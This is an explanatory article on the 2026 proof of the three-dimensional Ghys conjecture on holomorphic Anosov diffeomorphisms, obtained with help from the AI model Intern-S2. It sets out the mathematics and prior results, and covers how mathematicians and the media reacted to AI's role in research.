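# The proof of the three-dimensional Ghys conjecture with the AI model Intern-S2

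## What was announced and what the conjecture says

The Ghys conjecture is a problem in dynamical systems, the study of what happens when a rule is applied repeatedly. It concerns maps that stretch a space built from complex numbers in some directions and shrink it in all the others. The conjecture is that very few spaces admit such a map, and that all of them come from a short algebraic construction. The French mathematician Étienne Ghys raised the idea as a possibility in *Holomorphic Anosov systems* (1995), where he also proved it for spaces of complex dimension two.

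On 15 October 2026 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, announced a proof of the Ghys conjecture in complex dimension three. According to 凤凰网科技's *中国科学家用中国大模型，攻克世界级数学难题* (2026), which relayed the announcement on the news site ifeng the same morning, the proof came from a team led by Xu Disheng, a professor at Great Bay University and visiting scholar at the laboratory. The team worked with the laboratory's AI model Intern-S2, and a group at Peking University checked the result by computer. The paper's sole author, however, is Zhang Jiesong, a postdoctoral researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. In *Codimension-one holomorphic Anosov diffeomorphisms*, Zhang (2026) proves a theorem about a wider class of maps, from which the three-dimensional case follows. According to 黄's *中国科学家首次用中国大模型攻克世界级数学难题* (2026), a newspaper report that draws on the university's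 own account, Zhang wrote a doctorate under Xu and Gan Shaobo, has followed the Ghys conjecture since then, and joined the team as a visiting scholar at Xu's invitation. The preprint's arXiv number, which shows the month of submission, is from September 2026, so Zhang submitted it at least two weeks before the announcement.

### Complex manifolds and tori

In a complex manifold of dimension n, every point has a neighbourhood that n complex numbers can label. Where two such labellings overlap, the formula that converts one into the other must be holomorphic, meaning differentiable in the complex sense. Close to any point, a smooth map looks like a linear map, its derivative. For a holomorphic map, this derivative must also commute with multiplication by i. In one complex variable, the only such derivatives are rotations combined with changes of scale. The map that sends x + iy to 2x + iy is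 smooth but not holomorphic, because it turns small circles into ellipses.

The "three-dimensional" in the result's name counts complex dimensions. Each complex number is made up of two real numbers, so the space has six real dimensions. The conjecture also requires the space to be compact, which for a manifold means, roughly, that it is finite in extent and has no edge.

The simplest compact example is a torus. Treating two numbers in the complex plane as the same point whenever they differ by a Gaussian integer (a + bi, with a and b integers) gives the torus C/Z[i]. This is a unit square with opposite sides glued together, which has the shape of a doughnut's surface. In general, a complex torus is Cⁿ/Λ, where Λ is a lattice in Cⁿ, meaning a regular grid of translations that spans the whole space.

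A square lattice and a triangular one give doughnuts that can be continuously deformed into each other, but no holomorphic map with a holomorphic inverse takes one to the other. Such a map would have to come from a rule z → az + b on the plane, and rotating and rescaling a square grid never produces a triangular one. The two tori therefore have the same shape but different complex structures, where a complex structure is the rule for multiplying by i at each point. Zhang points out that from complex dimension three on, a complex manifold can have the shape of a torus without being Cⁿ/Λ for any lattice Λ.

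### Stretching and shrinking everywhere

The standard first example is a map on the real torus, the unit square with opposite sides glued. It applies the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), which sends a point (x, y) with real coordinates to (2x + y, x + y), and then drops the whole-number parts. The map respects the gluing because the matrix entries are whole numbers, and since the determinant is 1, its inverse is a map of the same kind.

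The eigenvalues of the matrix are (3 ± √5)/2, or about 2.618 and 0.382. Each step stretches distances along lines of slope 0.618 by the larger factor and shrinks distances along the perpendicular lines by the smaller one. Two points that start a thousandth apart in the stretching direction are more than 0.8 apart after seven steps, which is most of the width of the square. This stretching makes the motion chaotic, so a tiny error in the starting position soon ruins any forecast. Still, the motion has a lot of order, since every point with rational coordinates eventually returns to its start. For example, (1/5, 2/5) goes to (4/5, 3/5) and then back again.

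An Anosov diffeomorphism is a map that behaves like this on some compact manifold, whether or not a matrix produces it. (A diffeomorphism is a smooth map with a smooth inverse. The name Anosov is that of the Soviet mathematician Dmitri Anosov.) The exact definition asks for a splitting of the directions at each point x into a stable part Eˢ(x) and an unstable part Eᵘ(x). Together the two parts span all directions, they vary continuously with x, and the map f carries the stable part at x to the stable part at f(x), and likewise for the unstable part. There must also be a whole number k, the same for the entire space, such that

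‖Dfᵏ restricted to Eˢ(x)‖ < 1 and ‖(Dfᵏ restricted to Eᵘ(x))⁻¹‖ < 1 for every x.

Here Dfᵏ is the derivative of the map that applies f k times. At every point, it shortens every stable vector and lengthens every unstable one. Following the stable directions from any point traces out a stable leaf, a surface inside the space along which repeatedly applying f draws points together. Following the unstable directions traces out an unstable leaf, along which repeatedly applying f drives points apart.

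The map in the square example is not holomorphic when the square is viewed as C/Z[i], because it turns small circles into ellipses. If x and y are complex numbers instead, the same matrix acts on the complex torus (C/Z[i])², which has real dimension four. This map is holomorphic because multiplication by the matrix commutes with multiplication by i. It multiplies lengths by 2.618 along one complex direction and by 0.382 along another. Ghys gives the general construction, in which an invertible complex matrix that preserves a lattice and has no eigenvalue of modulus 1 induces a holomorphic Anosov diffeomorphism of the corresponding torus.

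For an example in complex dimension three, let M be the matrix with rows (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, −1), acting on (C/Z[i])³. It sends

(z₁, z₂, z₃) to (z₃, z₁, z₂ − z₃).

The determinant is again 1, and the characteristic polynomial is x³ + x² − 1. Its roots are about 0.755 and −0.877 ± 0.745i, and the complex pair has modulus about 1.151. None of the three roots has modulus 1, so M gives an Anosov map. The stable directions are the complex multiples of the vector (0.755, 1, 0.570), a space of complex dimension one. The unstable directions are the solutions of z₁ + 0.755z₂ + 0.570z₃ = 0, a space of complex dimension two. As a check, 0.755 × 1.151² is 1 up to rounding, so the shrinking cancels the stretching, as it must when the determinant is 1.

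M also shows why the definition allows k steps instead of only one. The vector (−1.325, 1, 1) satisfies the equation for unstable directions, but M first shortens it from length 1.94 to 1.66. The length stays at 1.66 after the second step and reaches 2.68 after the third. With k = 4, the condition holds for every unstable vector.

### When two maps count as the same

Suppose f acts on a space X and A acts on a space N. A conjugacy between f and A is an invertible map h from X to N with h∘f = A∘h, which means that applying f and then h gives the same point as applying h and then A. So h is a change of coordinates that turns f into A. The conjugacy is topological if h and its inverse are continuous, and biholomorphic if both are holomorphic. In the biholomorphic case, X and N are also isomorphic as complex manifolds.

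A topological conjugacy preserves which points return and after how many steps, but it need not preserve the rates of stretching. For example, bending the map in the real square example very slightly near its fixed point at the corner can change the stretching factor there from 2.618 to 2.62. By a theorem of John Franks and Anthony Manning, which Zhang recalls, every Anosov diffeomorphism of a torus is topologically conjugate to an algebraic one, so the bent map f still matches the original matrix A up to a continuous change of coordinates h. But h cannot be smooth in both directions. If it were, differentiating h∘f = A∘h at the fixed point would give Dh·Df = A·Dh, so Df and A would have the same eigenvalues, but 2.62 is an eigenvalue of Df and not of A.

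Smooth Anosov maps therefore come in huge families that agree with a matrix only after continuous distortion. Holomorphic maps leave much less room for this. In a paper of June 2026, Zhang (2026), in *Invariant complex structures for affine automorphisms*, turns the question around, fixing a smooth map and asking which complex structures on the space would make it holomorphic. Often there are none. An arbitrarily small change to a map and its first derivatives can create a point that returns to itself after some number of steps, with a real eigenvalue of multiplicity one for the round trip. No complex structure survives that, because the real eigenvalues of a map that commutes with multiplication by i have even multiplicity. (The real square example already fails on this ground, since 2.618 occurs once there. It occurs twice when the same matrix acts on (C/Z[i])².)

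### The statement of the conjecture

For real manifolds there was already a prediction, which goes back to Anosov and the American mathematician Stephen Smale: every Anosov diffeomorphism should be topologically conjugate to an algebraic map of a space called an infra-nilmanifold. It is still open. Ghys recalled it in 1995 and then remarked, with some caution, that in the holomorphic case "it might be true that" the conjugacy is holomorphic too. That remark is the Ghys conjecture. Written out in full:

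*Let f be a holomorphic Anosov diffeomorphism of a compact complex manifold X. Then there are a complex infra-nilmanifold N, a holomorphic affine automorphism A of N, and a biholomorphic map h from X to N such that h∘f = A∘h.*

An affine automorphism is one that comes from a symmetry of the underlying group followed by a translation. An example is the map z → Mz + c on a torus.

An infra-nilmanifold generalises the torus in two steps. To build a torus, one divides a group of translations by a lattice, and translations commute: the order in which one performs them makes no difference. For a nilmanifold one starts instead from a nilpotent group, where order can matter, but only to a limited degree. A small example is C³ with the multiplication

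(x, y, z)·(x′, y′, z′) = (x + x′, y + y′, z + z′ + x̄y′),

where x̄ is the complex conjugate of x. Zhang uses a doubled version of it to build an Anosov map in complex dimension six. Swapping the two factors changes only the last coordinate, and shifts of the last coordinate commute with everything, so the disorder stops there. Dividing such a group by a lattice gives a nilmanifold. It is a complex nilmanifold if it has a complex structure that looks the same after every left translation in the group.

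The second step divides again by a finite group of holomorphic affine symmetries in which only the identity fixes any point. The quotient is a complex infra-nilmanifold. Tori are the special case in which the group in the first step is commutative and the second step is skipped.

The second division is necessary, as an example in complex dimension four shows. Cantat (2004), in *Difféomorphismes holomorphes Anosov*, starts with a complex torus T of dimension two and lets the matrix with rows (3, 2) and (2, 1) act on each factor of T × T. Let τ be the point (1/2, 1/2) of T, and let j be the symmetry that sends (a, b) to (a + τ, −b). Applying j twice gives back every point, and j fixes none, since it always moves the first factor by half a period. The matrix sends τ to (5/2, 3/2), which is τ again once one drops whole numbers, so the Anosov map commutes with j and passes to the quotient of T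 × T by j. That quotient is not a torus. (The more familiar matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) would not do here: it sends τ to (1/2, 0), a different point.)

Yicai Global's *Chinese Scientists Use Shanghai AI Lab's Scientific Model to Solve First World-Class* (2026) fairly describes the conjecture as the question of whether the behaviour of chaotic systems can determine their geometric classification. The conjecture assumes only that the space X is a compact complex manifold with a holomorphic map that stretches and shrinks uniformly. A priori, X could be any of an enormous variety of manifolds, but the conclusion identifies it completely, including its complex structure, and gives a formula for the map.

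The conjecture assumes more than chaos. Cantat describes a surface obtained by blowing up the complex projective plane at ten suitably chosen points, which means replacing each point with the set of directions through it. The surface is very different from a torus, but it has a holomorphic automorphism with infinitely many periodic points and positive topological entropy, a standard measure of chaos. This automorphism lacks the uniformity that the conjecture requires. A map satisfying the hypothesis must stretch and shrink at every point, at rates that stay bounded away from 1, and it is hard for a space to have such a map.

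### Why dimension three means codimension one

Ghys proves that the stable and unstable directions of a holomorphic Anosov map f form complex subspaces. If iterating f shrinks a vector v, it shrinks iv at the same rate, because the derivative of f commutes with multiplication by i, which does not change lengths. So if v is stable, iv is too. The same argument applied to the inverse of f works for unstable vectors. Both subspaces therefore have complex dimensions, and these add up to the complex dimension of the space.

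There must be at least one stable and one unstable direction. If there were no stable directions, k steps of f would stretch the space in all directions at every point and so increase its total volume. But f maps the compact space one-to-one onto itself, so the total volume cannot change. The same argument with f run backwards rules out the case with no unstable directions.

In complex dimension three, the stable and unstable dimensions are whole numbers, each at least one, that add up to three, so one of them is 1 and the other is 2. M has one stable and two unstable complex dimensions, and its inverse has two stable and one unstable. Mathematicians call a holomorphic Anosov diffeomorphism codimension-one when its stable or unstable part has complex dimension one, so every such diffeomorphism in dimension three is codimension-one. This is why a paper with "codimension-one" in its title settles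 the three-dimensional conjecture. Its main result, Theorem A, is the following.

*Suppose that a compact complex manifold X has a holomorphic Anosov diffeomorphism f of codimension one. Then there are a complex torus N, a hyperbolic holomorphic automorphism A of N, and a biholomorphic map h from X to N such that h∘f = A∘h.*

A matrix is hyperbolic if it has no eigenvalue of modulus 1. For these maps the theorem is stronger than the conjecture, because it rules out every infra-nilmanifold except tori. In dimension three, every holomorphic Anosov map is, after a holomorphic change of coordinates, a matrix acting on C³/Λ for some lattice Λ, just as M acts on (C/Z[i])³.

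Theorem A applies in every complex dimension from two up, but it covers every case only in dimensions two and three. In dimension four, it covers the 1 + 3 and 3 + 1 splits of the directions but not the 2 + 2 split. Cantat's quotient of T × T has a 2 + 2 split and shows that a manifold of this kind need not be a torus. Zhang leaves the general conjecture open.

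## How the result has been interpreted

Most published comment on Zhang's theorem is about AI, with very little about complex manifolds. The laboratory and the Chinese state media present the proof as evidence that Chinese models can do frontier mathematics, and as a template for research in other fields. The people who worked on the proof make more modest claims. Both groups joined an existing argument, since OpenAI had announced solutions to famous problems in September and early October, and many leading mathematicians had objected.

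### The laboratory and the state media

The laboratory's first claim is that Chinese scientists had, for the first time, used a Chinese large model to solve a world-class mathematical problem. 盛 (2026), in *中国科研团队依托国产大模型 攻克三维Ghys猜想世界级数学难题*, reported this for the state broadcaster CCTV as a landmark for AI in basic mathematics and stressed the problem's difficulty. A longer account on the technology news site 雷峰网, *上海AI实验室“书生-S2”大模型进入前沿数学研究流程*, adds that Xie Junyi, a specialist in dynamical systems at Peking University, had tried the problem with an American model, OpenAI's GPT-6, before the paper appeared and found no proof. It then quotes, without attribution, the conclusion that Chinese models can also compete at the frontier of mathematics.

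That comparison does not show which model is better, because it rests on one failed attempt under different conditions. 雷峰网 does not report how long Xie tried or with what software. Intern-S2 ran inside a harness (software that splits up a task, runs the model repeatedly and stores the results) built for research mathematics, and two people who knew the problem well repeatedly corrected its approach.

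The second claim is about method. The laboratory says mathematics has depended on long, solitary exploration by geniuses. In this project, the model explored many lines of argument at once, and the mathematicians judged which ones deserved more work. The system kept the useful results, and the mathematicians' corrections set the direction of the next round. According to Yicai Global, the laboratory believes other fields can use the same process wherever there are a huge number of possibilities and few experts.

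Research in this field requires trying a great many ideas, most of which fail, and only a few people can tell a promising failure from a hopeless one. If a machine tries the ideas, those few people can spend their time judging the results. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, also thinks that the older and more basic a problem is, the more AI could speed up work on it. The laboratory plans to turn what it built into a module of its research platform, Duanyan, apply it to other disciplines with a similar mathematical structure, and add any new abilities to the platform.

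So far, only one proof supports the claim that the method can be copied, and it solved a problem where Zhang already knew where the difficulties lay. The method still needs a scarce expert, and nobody has tested how it performs without one. In mathematics, unlike in most sciences, a computer can check a finished argument line by line. Each round of feedback would take far longer in fields where the only check is a laboratory experiment or a clinical trial. The contrast with a solitary genius also doesn't fit this problem well, because Xu had worked on the three-dimensional case with his adviser, Artur Avila, and then with Zhang, before the model was involved.

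### The people who did the work

In *国产大模型攻克世界级数学难题，AI正在改写数学研究*, an article for the business news outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) interviewed Zhang, Xu and a researcher from the laboratory. Zhang described mathematical work as posing a question, answering it, verifying and understanding the answer, and then applying the result. Zhang said that proving was the hardest part before AI, but that how people ask questions, understand the answers and build on them now matters more.

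Zhang expects the meaning of mathematical questions to change as the technology changes, and compares this to the question of what to eat. In ancient times that question was probably about how to fill a stomach, while today it is more likely to be about taste and nutrition. On this view, a problem like the Ghys conjecture is a marker, and the real aim is to understand the objects involved better and to use that understanding.

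Zhao Haiteng, a young researcher at the laboratory, called AI a tool that raises the amount of intellectual work a person can do in a given time. In Zhao's view, a model with enough computing power can do as much work in a day as a mathematician has time to do on one problem in a year. If so, mathematicians could return to questions they had shelved because the work would take too long. Zhao does not expect AI to compete with people or replace them, because people still decide which research is worth doing and where it should go. This remark was about how people and models work together now, though, and Zhao gave no reason in it why people must always direct the research.

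Xu sees the value of solving such a problem in the methods and tools that people invent along the way, which may help later work in mathematics and other sciences. He did not promise practical uses in the next month or two. 黄 also reports that Xu hopes the result is only a beginning and will lead to new lines of research and even new branches of mathematics. The value of the methods is harder to establish than the theorem's correctness, which a computer can confirm, because it depends on whether other mathematicians use them on other problems.

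### The Fields medallists' statement

On 11 September 2026, 34 days before the laboratory's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration against the way AI companies were using their subject. Tao (2026) posted the full text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The Ghys proof did not prompt the declaration. Howlett writes in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that it came a week after AI solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics. Pachter (2026) writes in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* that the apparent trigger was OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. A week after its publication, the declaration had more than 7,000 signatures, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment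 of AI in Mathematics"* (2026).

The medallists accept that models can now solve major problems, but they object to companies using these problems as benchmarks for a model's ability. They argue that, until recently, a solution reliably meant that somebody had found new ideas. Other mathematicians then studied those ideas, simplified them in talks and discussions, and ideally got them into a textbook that a student could follow. Solving the problem was therefore a "tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. If a model can solve a problem without providing that understanding, counting solutions no longer measures progress towards the goal, and the medallists fear that producing solutions ever faster could do harm.

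The medallists describe several kinds of harm. Companies often rush to announce results before anyone has written the proof up properly, separated out the new ideas or credited earlier authors, which raises questions of plagiarism. Supervisors choose problems partly to develop their students' skills, and that training takes time and human contact. Ideas from a machine also need willing mathematicians to develop them and pass them on. The medallists still think that AI could speed up genuine understanding, and they say that much will depend on the people who control it.

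Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agreed in a reply on Proofs and Prompts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but pointed out that the standards for understanding and for proof have kept changing. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb, so a proof that takes many people to interpret would not be new. Pachter thinks the medallists are right about the companies but too kind to their own profession, which in his view has not looked after students and ideas with the care they describe. He also notes that people who complain of rushed announcements admit they had no time to consult more widely.

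The medallists' concern about benchmarks is the one that applies most directly to the Ghys proof. 黄 reports that the laboratory wanted to move its model from competition questions to research problems, and to use hard ones to force the model to improve. 黄 also calls the conjecture a touchstone for mathematical reasoning. The laboratory is a research institute and the medallists wrote about companies, but the practice is the one they describe. However, Xu and Zhang had wanted to prove this conjecture for years, for reasons unrelated to testing a model.

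The complaint about haste is much weaker here. Zhang's complete paper was online well before the publicity, and Zhang takes responsibility for it. The paper cites earlier theorems that it uses, such as the one by Franks and Manning, and the Peking University group checked all four of its main theorems in Lean, a program that verifies every logical step. Who deserves credit is less clear, because the paper has one author while the publicity credits a team and a model.

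The case suggests both a benefit and a drawback for students. Zhang, a junior researcher, had been stuck at a few key points and used the model to get past them, which is close to the kind of help the medallists would welcome. However, future doctoral students have one fewer problem to learn from. A single theorem is not mass production, though the laboratory's plan to repeat the cycle of breakthrough, packaging and reuse could lead to it. Avila, who knew from experience how hard the three-dimensional case was, is among the 25 signatories.

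### Yau Shing-Tung's case for joining in

Yau Shing-Tung, a Fields Medalist and professor at Tsinghua University, spoke on 11 October, when he launched an alliance of mathematical institutes that will work on AI. His remarks were not about the Ghys proof, which the laboratory announced four days later. Discussion at the time centred on OpenAI's release, on 6 October, of 722 manuscripts written by an internal model. *丘成桐谈AI对数学研究的影响* (中国青年报, 2026) reports that Tao had reposted a call from a new association of mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The call argued that such a release is a display of power and not scholarship. OpenAI had withdrawn three of the manuscripts after a day because of an error.

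Yau compared the change to a tsunami and urged mathematicians to surf the wave instead of hiding from it. His main reason is that truth comes first. According to 中国青年报's *丘成桐、席南华等数学家探讨AI对数学冲击* (2026), he borrowed the Chinese saying that the colour of a cat does not matter, and said mathematicians should get the truth by whatever means they can and discuss afterwards how to digest it. He also thinks AI advances knowledge in a new way. He likened the small steps that a few people at a time took in the past to differentiation, and AI's gathering of everything people have thought so far to integration.

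In an essay of 3 November, 数理人文's *丘成桐：关于AI与数学的思考* (2026), Yau describes seeing this effect on his own work. Many mathematicians had tried to settle his conjecture about the places where a vibrating shape stays still. He writes that OpenAI's model proved the upper bound he had predicted for smooth closed surfaces, and then constructed counterexamples in three dimensions and above.

Yau called the present the most exciting time for scholars and also the most dangerous, and he worries that young mathematicians are losing heart. In the essay, he insists that having a proof is different from understanding it, and that people deserve less credit for an AI-assisted result if they understand little of it. He suggests that someone who proved the Riemann hypothesis with AI might earn a doctorate if they put in only a little work, and would probably get no prize if they put in none. He recalls that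 researchers neglected the older methods of analysis when computers began to simulate fluid flow, and he thinks the subject went somewhat astray as a result.

Yau and the medallists agree that the goal is understanding, but Yau would collect the proofs now and digest them later. The medallists fear that the digesting will not happen, because the answers arrive too fast and too few people will want to do it. Mathematicians can digest a single paper by a specialist, but not 722 manuscripts in a day. At the alliance's launch, He Xuhua, a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, welcomed AI as a source of ideas in an interview with 韩 (2026), in *如何应对AI冲击？*. He also said that AI must not lower the standard of proof and that nobody should publish unconfirmed results as established ones, a condition the Ghys proof meets.

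Yau also sees limits to what AI can do. He believes that it answers questions other people have posed, and doubts that it could come up with a new concept on the scale of Descartes's coordinates. These limits may not last, given that as recently as June, CGTN's *丘成桐：AI擅长“帮点小忙”，但离颠覆性改变数学还差得远* (2026) reported him saying that AI was good at small favours but a long way from upending mathematics.

Yau was less confident in Chinese models than the laboratory was four days later. He told 韩 that they were still well behind foreign models in frontier science, because foreign companies had brought leading scholars together while Chinese researchers worked in scattered groups. 金 (2026) reports in *丘成桐谈AI与数学* that Yau's alliance intends to have about 1,000 mathematicians build a model for mathematics. The Ghys proof is consistent with his view, since one success does not rule out a general lag. It may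 even support his plan, because the laboratory had already brought in a working mathematician, Xu, to advise on the model's training.

### Reactions from specialists

Xie is the only named specialist in dynamics outside the team known to have commented. Xie, an invited speaker at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, told 雷峰网 that the difficulty begins with the real version, which is still open, and called the complex version an important and very difficult problem. Xie was assessing the conjecture and did not address the merits of the proof. Xie works at the same Peking University centre as Dong Bin, one of the leaders of the group that checked the proof, so an opinion from someone less closely connected to that group would carry more weight.

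The laboratory's publicity also quotes an unnamed source abroad as saying that the depth of thought far exceeded expectations. The remark seems to concern the model's reasoning more than the theorem. No public comment by Ghys or Cantat, and no criticism of the proof, has been found in Chinese or English. Seven weeks is a short time for specialists to absorb a paper like this one, so little can be inferred from the lack of comment.

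### Where the views part

Accounts differ on what the model contributed. Yicai Global wrote that a Chinese model had solved the problem, whereas the laboratory said that Chinese scientists had solved it with a model. Zhao gave the model even less credit, calling it a "tool". Zhang told Liu that some of the model's ideas were illuminating and came from geometry he did not know well, while others led nowhere until people sifted them.

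The size of the advance is also in question. 雷峰网 reports that specialists rank the Ghys conjecture among the most important open problems in dynamics, while 黄 uses an almost identical sentence without the word "most". Both describe the whole conjecture, not the three-dimensional case. Speaking of AI's results in general, Xi Nanhua, president of the Chinese Mathematical Society, told 韩 that they are so far single bricks in a building that is nowhere near complete.

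An article in 雷峰网 cites unnamed people in the industry for the claim that the result is a first. It also credits Peking University with an earlier national first, an AI system that settled the Anderson conjecture on its own. Whether the two claims conflict depends on what counts as a Chinese model and what counts as a world-class problem.

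## What was known before 2026 and what was missing

By the start of 2026, the three-dimensional Ghys conjecture was partly proved. Ghys had shown that a space of complex dimension three has the shape of a torus if it has a holomorphic Anosov map with a dense orbit, meaning that the successive positions of some point under the map come arbitrarily close to every point of the space. Nobody had proved this without assuming a dense orbit, or shown that the complex structure must also be that of a torus.

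### Results for real manifolds

By the Franks–Manning theorem, every Anosov diffeomorphism of an infra-nilmanifold, not only of a torus, is topologically conjugate to an affine one. But the theorem applies only when the space is already known to be an infra-nilmanifold. The Anosov–Smale conjecture would guarantee this, and Xu and Zhang (2024) note in *On holomorphic partially hyperbolic systems* that every known example agrees with it. Franks and Sheldon Newhouse proved the conjecture in codimension one, where the stable or the unstable leaves are real curves. Their result never applies to holomorphic Anosov maps, whose leaves have at least two real dimensions. Ghys also found that some earlier arguments for real maps did not carry over, because they rely on the order of points along a line and the complex plane has no such order.

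The conjugacy h in the Franks–Manning theorem is Hölder continuous, meaning the distance between h(x) and h(y) is at most a constant times some fixed positive power of the distance between x and y. The power can be less than 1, so h may not have a derivative everywhere. For example, the bent map from the first section stretches by 2.62 at the corner, where the matrix A stretches by 2.618. If we apply the inverse of the bent map k times to a point on the stretching curve through the corner, the point's distance from the corner shrinks like 2.62⁻ᵏ, but the distance of its image under h shrinks only like 2.618⁻ᵏ. The ratio of the second distance to the first grows without limit, doubling about every 920 steps, so h has no derivative at the corner.

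A topological conjugacy to a torus gives no information about the complex structure, which is a rule for multiplying tangent vectors by i. A map without derivatives does not carry tangent vectors from one space to the other, so it cannot carry over this rule.

### What Ghys proved in 1995

We can assume that the stable leaves have complex dimension one, as they do for the matrix M in the first section. If the unstable leaves do instead, we can replace the map by its inverse. Each leaf is a complex manifold, but the leaves may not fit together holomorphically.

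For example, take the lines w = c + c̄z in C², one for each complex number c, with |z| < 1. Each is a complex line, and no two of them cross. But sliding along them from z = 0 to z = 1/2 moves c = a + bi to 1.5a + 0.5bi. This sliding map, called a holonomy, turns circles into ellipses, so it is not holomorphic. The direction field of a family of complex leaves is holomorphic exactly when its holonomies are.

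Ghys proved in his Proposition 2.2 that the unstable direction field is holomorphic in this setting. Let h be the map that slides points along unstable leaves from one stable leaf to another. Running f backwards k times draws each point and its image under h together, because they lie on the same unstable leaf. The slide between them then changes lengths by a factor that tends to 1 as k grows. Running f forwards k times returns the points to their original positions. On a stable leaf, which has one complex dimension, f only rotates and rescales small shapes, so this step adds no distortion. Therefore h does not distort small shapes either, which in one complex dimension makes it holomorphic.

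The argument fails for the stable direction field. Sliding along stable leaves connects unstable leaves, which have complex dimension two in a threefold (a manifold of complex dimension three). In complex dimension two, a holomorphic map can distort shapes, as (z₁, z₂) → (2z₁, 3z₂) does, so the trip back can magnify a small distortion. On a surface, both kinds of leaf have complex dimension one, so Ghys could apply the proposition to f and to its inverse and show that both direction fields are holomorphic.

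Theorem A, the surface case, builds on this symmetry and needs no dense orbit. Ghys unrolls the surface into its universal cover, as a torus unrolls into a plane. The two families of leaves give a one-to-one map from the cover into a product of two spheres, each the complex plane plus a point at infinity. Ghys shows that the image is either C × C or the whole product minus the graph of a homeomorphism between the spheres. The second case is impossible. The symmetries that roll the cover back up act on each sphere by Möbius maps z → (az + b)/(cz + d), and every Möbius map fixes some point. In the second case, that point would correspond to a leaf that the symmetry maps to itself, but only the identity maps a leaf to itself. In the first case, the symmetries act on each factor C without fixed points, so they are translations and the surface is a complex torus.

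Theorem B covers codimension one in every dimension, but Ghys had to assume a dense orbit and obtained only a topological conclusion. He showed that the space is homeomorphic to a torus and that f is topologically conjugate to a linear automorphism of that torus.

The proof uses the dense orbit in one step. Each stable leaf is a copy of C, with a natural coordinate that is unique up to a change z → az + b. The holonomies, which slide discs from one stable leaf to another along the unstable leaves, are Möbius maps in these coordinates. A Möbius map can send a finite point to infinity, so a holonomy defined on a small disc might not extend to the whole leaf. If f has a dense orbit, there is a measure on the stable leaves that the holonomies preserve and that is positive on every disc. Ghys shows that a disc can't grow without limit as it slides, because its measure stays the same. Every holonomy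 therefore extends to a whole leaf.

After that, the unstable leaves in the universal cover correspond to the points of C, and the symmetries that roll the cover up into the original space act on C as translations. Because translations commute, Ghys deduces that the space has the homotopy type of a torus (roughly, it is a torus up to continuous deformation). A known theorem in topology then implies that it is homeomorphic to a torus, and the Franks–Manning theorem gives the conjugacy.

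Nobody has proved that every Anosov diffeomorphism has a dense orbit, so the assumption may exclude some of them. It excludes no known example, because each one is conjugate to an algebraic diffeomorphism and therefore has a dense orbit.

### Cantat's theorem for projective manifolds

In 2004 Cantat removed the assumption of a dense orbit, but only for projective manifolds, which are those defined by polynomial equations in complex projective space. If such a manifold has a holomorphic Anosov diffeomorphism of codimension one, it is a complex torus and the map is linear. Cantat also proved that, in any codimension, if both direction fields are holomorphic, the manifold has a finite cover that is a torus, and the map comes from a linear automorphism of that torus.

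The proofs use algebraic geometry. Jean-Pierre Demailly and Thomas Peternell proved that either spheres (rational curves) fill a projective manifold, or its canonical bundle satisfies a weak positivity condition. Cantat shows that in the second case, if the manifold has an Anosov map, its first Chern class must vanish. This class is a basic measure of how twisted the tangent directions are, and a structure theorem applies to manifolds where it vanishes. None of these results is available for a general compact complex manifold.

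Cantat describes the codimension-one result as only a slight generalisation of Ghys's. Every projective manifold is Kähler, meaning it has a metric closely tied to its complex structure, and a compact Kähler manifold homeomorphic to a torus is a complex torus. So for a projective manifold, Theorem B already settles the complex structure whenever there is a dense orbit. But the Ghys conjecture does not assume that the space is Kähler. Since complex tori are Kähler, a proof has to establish that the space is too.

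### Why the shape of a torus is not enough

Catanese's *Deformation types of real and complex manifolds* shows that a compact complex manifold of dimension n is a complex torus if it has the same integral cohomology ring as a torus (an algebraic record of its shape) and n independent closed holomorphic 1-forms. Every complex torus Cⁿ/Λ has such forms, namely the differentials dz₁, …, dzₙ of its coordinates. Because the forms are closed, their integrals along a path do not change when the path deforms with its ends fixed. In the test, these integrals serve as coordinates on the manifold, defined up to a lattice. A space with the shape of a torus always has enough of these forms in complex dimensions one and two, but may not in dimension three or higher.

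The known counterexamples in dimension three go back to André Blanchard in the early 1950s and to Andrew Sommese, who gave the construction in a more general form. Catanese, Oguiso and Peternell (2009), in *On volume preserving complex structures on real tori*, describe it as follows. Take a complex torus B of dimension one and attach a copy of C² to each of its points. In each copy, choose a nonzero vector (s₁, s₂) that varies holomorphically from point to point. If the copies formed an ordinary product with B, the vector would have to be constant, because a compact space has no other holomorphic functions. So the construction glues the copies together with a twist, given by a line bundle L of degree at least 2, which allows the vector to vary. Now consider the four vectors

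(s₁, s₂), (is₁, −is₂), (−s₂, s₁), (is₂, is₁).

They are the products of (s₁, s₂) with the quaternion units, so as real vectors they are perpendicular and equally long. Their integer combinations form a lattice in each copy of C². Dividing each copy by its lattice gives a complex manifold X made up of two-dimensional complex tori, one over each point of B.

As a real manifold, X is a six-dimensional torus, because the four vectors give real coordinates on every copy of C² and these fit together over the whole of B. The complex structure is still twisted, which can be seen by counting the holomorphic fields that attach to each point a product u∧v∧w of three tangent vectors, a kind of complex volume element. On a complex torus of dimension three, all such fields are multiples of a single one, but on X the number of independent ones is twice the degree of L, so at least four.

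When Catanese and colleagues wrote, no other threefolds were known to be homeomorphic to a torus without being complex tori. They asked whether there are also examples with a trivial canonical bundle, meaning that they have a holomorphic 3-form that never vanishes, like dz₁∧dz₂∧dz₃ on a torus. They ruled this out in dimension three if the threefold has a non-constant meromorphic function (one that may have poles), but the case without such functions remained open. So there was no classification of complex structures on the six-dimensional torus that could complete Ghys's topological theorem, and a proof had to get the complex structure from the Anosov map itself.

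### Dynamics on non-standard tori

Xu and Zhang showed that a non-standard torus can carry partially hyperbolic holomorphic maps. These maps shrink in the stable directions and stretch in the unstable ones, and also have central directions, along which they shrink less than in the stable directions and stretch less than in the unstable ones.

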